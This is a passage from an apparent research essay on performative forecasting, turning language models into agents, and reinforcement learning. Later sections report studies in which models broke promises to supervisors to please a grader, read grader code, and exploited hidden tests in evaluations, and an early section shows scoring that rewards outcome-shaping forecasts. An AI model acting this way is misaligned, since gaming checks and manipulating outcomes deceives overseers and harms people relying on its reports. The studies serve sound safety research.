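Forecasts of 5% and 70% are both accurate, but 5% has the lower loss because the outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast of 30% also has a lower loss than the accurate forecast of 70%. Selecting systems for low loss on their published forecasts would therefore push them towards forecasts that keep depositors calm.

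This selection favours predictable outcomes, whether or not the bank survives. If a forecast of 99% set off a panic that made a run 99% likely instead of 70%, the forecast would be accurate and have a loss of only 0.06, so selection would favour it even though it would ruin the bank.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a similar bank as an example. They prove that, when a forecast influences the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not an accurate one. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.3 plus half the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 60%. But if the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast p has an expected penalty of

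0.3 − 0.1p

An honest forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% makes the event only 80% likely, yet its expected squared error is lower, at 0.20. For questions with two possible outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability as small as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this in general.

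Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the push toward predictable outcomes. At each step, training holds the current chance of each outcome fixed and changes only the forecast. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 30% ends at 5%, and one that starts at 60% ends at 70%. The starting forecast determines which accurate forecast the system reaches, and the system gains nothing by making depositors more predictable.

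Training on fixed past data also avoids rewarding a model for influencing what it predicts, because its forecasts cannot change events that have already happened, such as past bank runs. That reward could return if a company compared several forecasters in use and built its next system from the one with the best record, even if it trained each of them only on past data.

Someone still has to decide which forecast to publish. In Scientist AI, the scaffold looks for forecasts that would remain accurate after publication and chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less expected harm. In the bank example, this rule would choose 5%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests instead having the system forecast what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. Because this forecast ignores the answer's influence, it may be wrong once people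 act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another remedy, zero-sum competition between predictors.

### Tests on existing models

Researchers could test several of these premises now. They could check whether a model separates truth from popular opinion by asking it whether a claim is true and whether people would assert it, then varying the wording or language. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on data in their format as an early experiment, although their final design would not start from one.

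To test whether a model's behaviour comes from imitating human drives, researchers could compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. If the base model already protects other AI systems, even when doing so makes it perform the task less well, imitation becomes a more likely explanation. If imitation is the cause, training a similar model on claims attributed to their sources should reduce the behaviour.

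A simulated bank would be a good way to test self-fulfilling forecasts. Researchers could train one group of models on fixed records and select another for the accuracy of its published forecasts. They could then raise the effect of a panic from 70% to 99%. Only the second group should shift towards causing panics.

The safety bound is easier to refute than to confirm. Researchers could train many networks to the same loss and search each one for coordinated errors that would let a simulated harm through. If many networks had such errors, C_bad and R_shell could not both be small. But if the search found none in 1,000 independently trained networks, up to 0.3% of networks trained this way could still have them, at the 95% confidence level.

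## What changes when a predictor is trained on outcomes or run as an agent?

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe is still a proposal, but developers have turned many language models into agents. They use two methods, usually together. A scaffold runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it writes. Outcome-based training, mostly reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. If the step from predictor to agent is short, these additions should be small compared with the earlier training and still change a great deal.

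### From tools to agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even a very powerful AI need not be an agent. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work the same way, and that it would be safer if it did. Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would lose out commercially, because a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and costs more to use. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to run.

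So far the market has favored agents, as Gwern argued it would. Liron, a software engineer who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes in a February 2026 interview that describing a change to a coding agent had become quicker than opening a file he had written a year earlier. He said the agent took half an hour to do jobs that would have filled a weekend. But these agents still resemble Karnofsky's tool in that they finish the job, stop and wait for the next instruction. This surprised Liron, who had expected any capable agent to push its task to extremes.

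A basic scaffold for a coding agent is a short loop:

1. The code gives the model the user's task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes an action, such as a command to run the tests.
3. The code executes the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

The scaffold is simpler than the planner in the argument's second premise, because none of its code predicts where an action would lead or compares such predictions. It uses the model as a policy. Any weighing of consequences happens in the model's activations or its written reasoning.

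*Steering systems* claims that most of the agency in such systems comes from the few lines of code that join the parts. That code does let the system act, but the same loop achieves almost nothing with a weak model. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. With a list of possible actions at each step, the model succeeded in 11.5% of attempts. Without the list, it succeeded in 0.02% and gave the game no valid action to execute at 98% of steps.

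A better model therefore makes a better agent with no change to the code. *Steering systems* warns that a system could suddenly become dangerous in this way, even if each of its parts is safe on its own.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from pretraining, where they learn to imitate human text, which would mean that reinforcement learning adds little. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* cites three 2025 papers in support.

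Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they started from caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model (one with only pretraining) with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

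To see how both results can hold, suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. Its chance of solving a given one at least once in 256 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts, and training raises that rate to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 40% with one attempt (pass@1), but falls from 92% to 50% with 256 attempts (pass@256). In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. When the researchers read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 problems it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24.

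In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) obtained much of the benefit without any training. Their program has a base model write part of an answer, then rewrite everything after a randomly chosen point. The program keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours text the model gives a high probability. Repeating this approximates sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability.

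The method favours openings that lead to one very likely answer. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks the first opening 40% of the time. After raising each answer's probability to the fourth power, the share becomes

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 84%

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, a subject the reinforcement learning did not cover, the method scored 57.3%, slightly higher than the trained model's 53.7%. It generated about nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once. The method is a search, but its only objective is the probability the model assigns to the text.

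In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to use each kind of reasoning at the right time. They identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step in each trained model. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's activations that makes it take that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers, while the trained model ran alongside it and determined when to apply each change.

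For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained versions, although the researchers steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, it closed 11%. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. But the hybrid works only alongside the trained model, so knowing when to use those abilities is a substantial part of the skill.

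The changes to the weights can be small too. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 part of the change captures most of the gain in reasoning. A rank-1 change to a grid of weights is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so describing such a change to a 4,000 by 4,000 grid takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

### What the 2026 results add

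A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so these papers may soon be outdated. Two 2026 studies support the finding about ordinary reinforcement learning, but one also shows how to overcome the limit.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual reinforcement learning method fails on problems the model can't yet solve. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If a problem is just beyond the model's ability and every attempt scores 0, the average is also 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

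To fix this, the researchers used repeated sampling to find such problems and trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied some of the new ideas, so this does not show that reinforcement learning found them alone. However, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve.

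Che and colleagues asked whether learning to predict the world better is what makes an agent better. They rewarded Qwen for predicting what ALFWorld would display after an action. One version earned rewards for matching the true result and another for matching a result from an unrelated moment in the game. For a third version, a coin flip decided the reward. The table gives the results when the game listed the possible actions:

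| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Matching the true result | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Matching an unrelated result | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Coin flips carry no information about heating apples, so the model must already have had the knowledge behind that gain. After training, all three versions got stuck in loops less often and wrote fewer actions that failed. Without the list of actions, the version trained on true results succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with about 14% for the other two. In a second game, about science experiments, no version succeeded in more than 2% of attempts.

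These comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how much the largest commercial models gain from their far longer training.

### A small addition can redirect a model

A small contribution from reinforcement learning fits Byrnes's explanation of why present models aren't ruthless. The outline of Liron's interview calls this later training a "thin layer" of consequentialism. But a small contribution also supports the short-step argument, because if the predictor already had most of the ability, it took little extra training to direct that ability at a task.

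Training can change how a model uses its abilities without adding much to them. In the two-room experiment, a minus sign made the planner flee instead of pursue, without giving it any new information. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a 2026 forum post on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, similarly argues that such training changes what a model tends to do. A small addition to a model could therefore be enough to give it a bad objective as well as a good one.

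### Better agents, worse predictors

Training a predictor to act as an agent can make it worse at prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared open models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. After this training, the models were worse at predicting every kind of text tested, including conversations with chat assistants. Fine-tuning both versions on the same text did not close the gap.

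A model that has to act benefits from committing itself, and this makes it a worse predictor. Suppose a text could continue in ten equally likely ways. A good predictor gives each a probability of 10%, for a log loss of 2.3 nats. A writer with a favourite might give one continuation 91% and the others 1% each. Its average loss on other people's text would then be

−0.1 log 0.91 − 0.9 log 0.01 ≈ 4.2 nats

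On its own text, the loss would be only 0.5 nats.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When continuing its own text, a trained model gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for a base model. When they sampled 100 answers to each of 80 questions, the trained models repeatedly used the same phrases in the same order. The researchers suggest that these phrases serve as an outline for the answer. They argue that the trade-off may be fundamental for a model of fixed size. An agent carrying out a long plan must be able to rely on its own later actions, while a predictor must preserve all the uncertainty about what someone else might write.

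The repeated phrases are weak evidence of planning, because a model that had learned a stock answer would repeat itself too. The reward also came from people's preferences between answers, not from effects in the world. Developers can avoid the trade-off by keeping prediction and action separate, as the Dreamer 4 team did by freezing the main network before training a policy. Li and colleagues themselves suggest combining a predictor with a separate agent. But a single network trained to act may forecast less accurately than it did before.

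### Do models learn to pursue reward?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that tries to get a high score from the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

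Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

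The researchers applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training.

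A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what can't explain these results, because both copies would have broken the promise about equally often. The late version adapted to what it believed the grader would reward, which resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents. But the results could also come from a more flexible habit. The model might have learned to work out the grader's standard and meet it without aiming at the score, as a writer follows a magazine's house style. To test this, researchers could teach the model that no grader will score the task. A model that follows the standard out of habit should keep following it, while one that pursues the score would have no reason to.

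Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, as in deceptive alignment. The version of o3 they tested was not a finished product, since it lacked the safety training that developers normally add. But the unmodified version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI has released, also shifted towards the grader's preference, by 33 percentage points on average. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

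### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking might spread because working out what the grader rewards helps in every kind of task, while a shortcut that suits one kind is useless in most others. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this idea with a simple mathematical model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it starts out very rare.

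A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as likely as a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each time training reinforces either one, its weight grows by 10%, and there is enough computing for 60 rounds. In a single environment, both grow equally and the habit stays 100 times as likely. With ten environments and ten separate habits, each habit grows in only six rounds, while the general strategy grows in all 60. The general strategy then ends up

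1.1⁵⁴ / 100 ≈ 1.7

times as likely as any one of the habits.

The same arithmetic applies to any strategy that helps everywhere, including reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. So varied training could make good general habits more common, as well as an interest in reward. Which one became dominant would depend partly on how common each was at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this with another simple model, in which the tendencies an AI has before reinforcement learning can reinforce themselves during it.

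### What cheating reveals

Some agents cheat on the tasks that test them. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. They also ran their own tests for reward-seeking, in which early and late versions of o3 looked for the grader or read its code in up to a third of runs.

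A cheating rate does not measure how strongly a model pursues a score. An agent might cheat often because training rewarded a particular shortcut, such as writing code that only handles the test cases, and it now repeats that shortcut on tasks that look similar. An agent that rarely cheats might not be pursuing the score, or it might recognise the scenario as a test of honesty. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models treating a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and siding with the user for that reason.

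More elaborate cheating is harder to explain as habit. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. That information was useful only for a later submission. Even so, reinforcement learning can reward a two-step trick just as it rewards a Sokoban push whose benefit comes later, so the model could come to use the trick routinely, without a new search each time.

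Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by truthfully telling the agent that a familiar shortcut no longer earns points. An agent acting from habit would probably keep using the shortcut for a while, but one pursuing the score should drop it at once and may look for another. If the agent stops cheating and does the job properly, researchers would still have to check whether it does the job properly when the job earns nothing.
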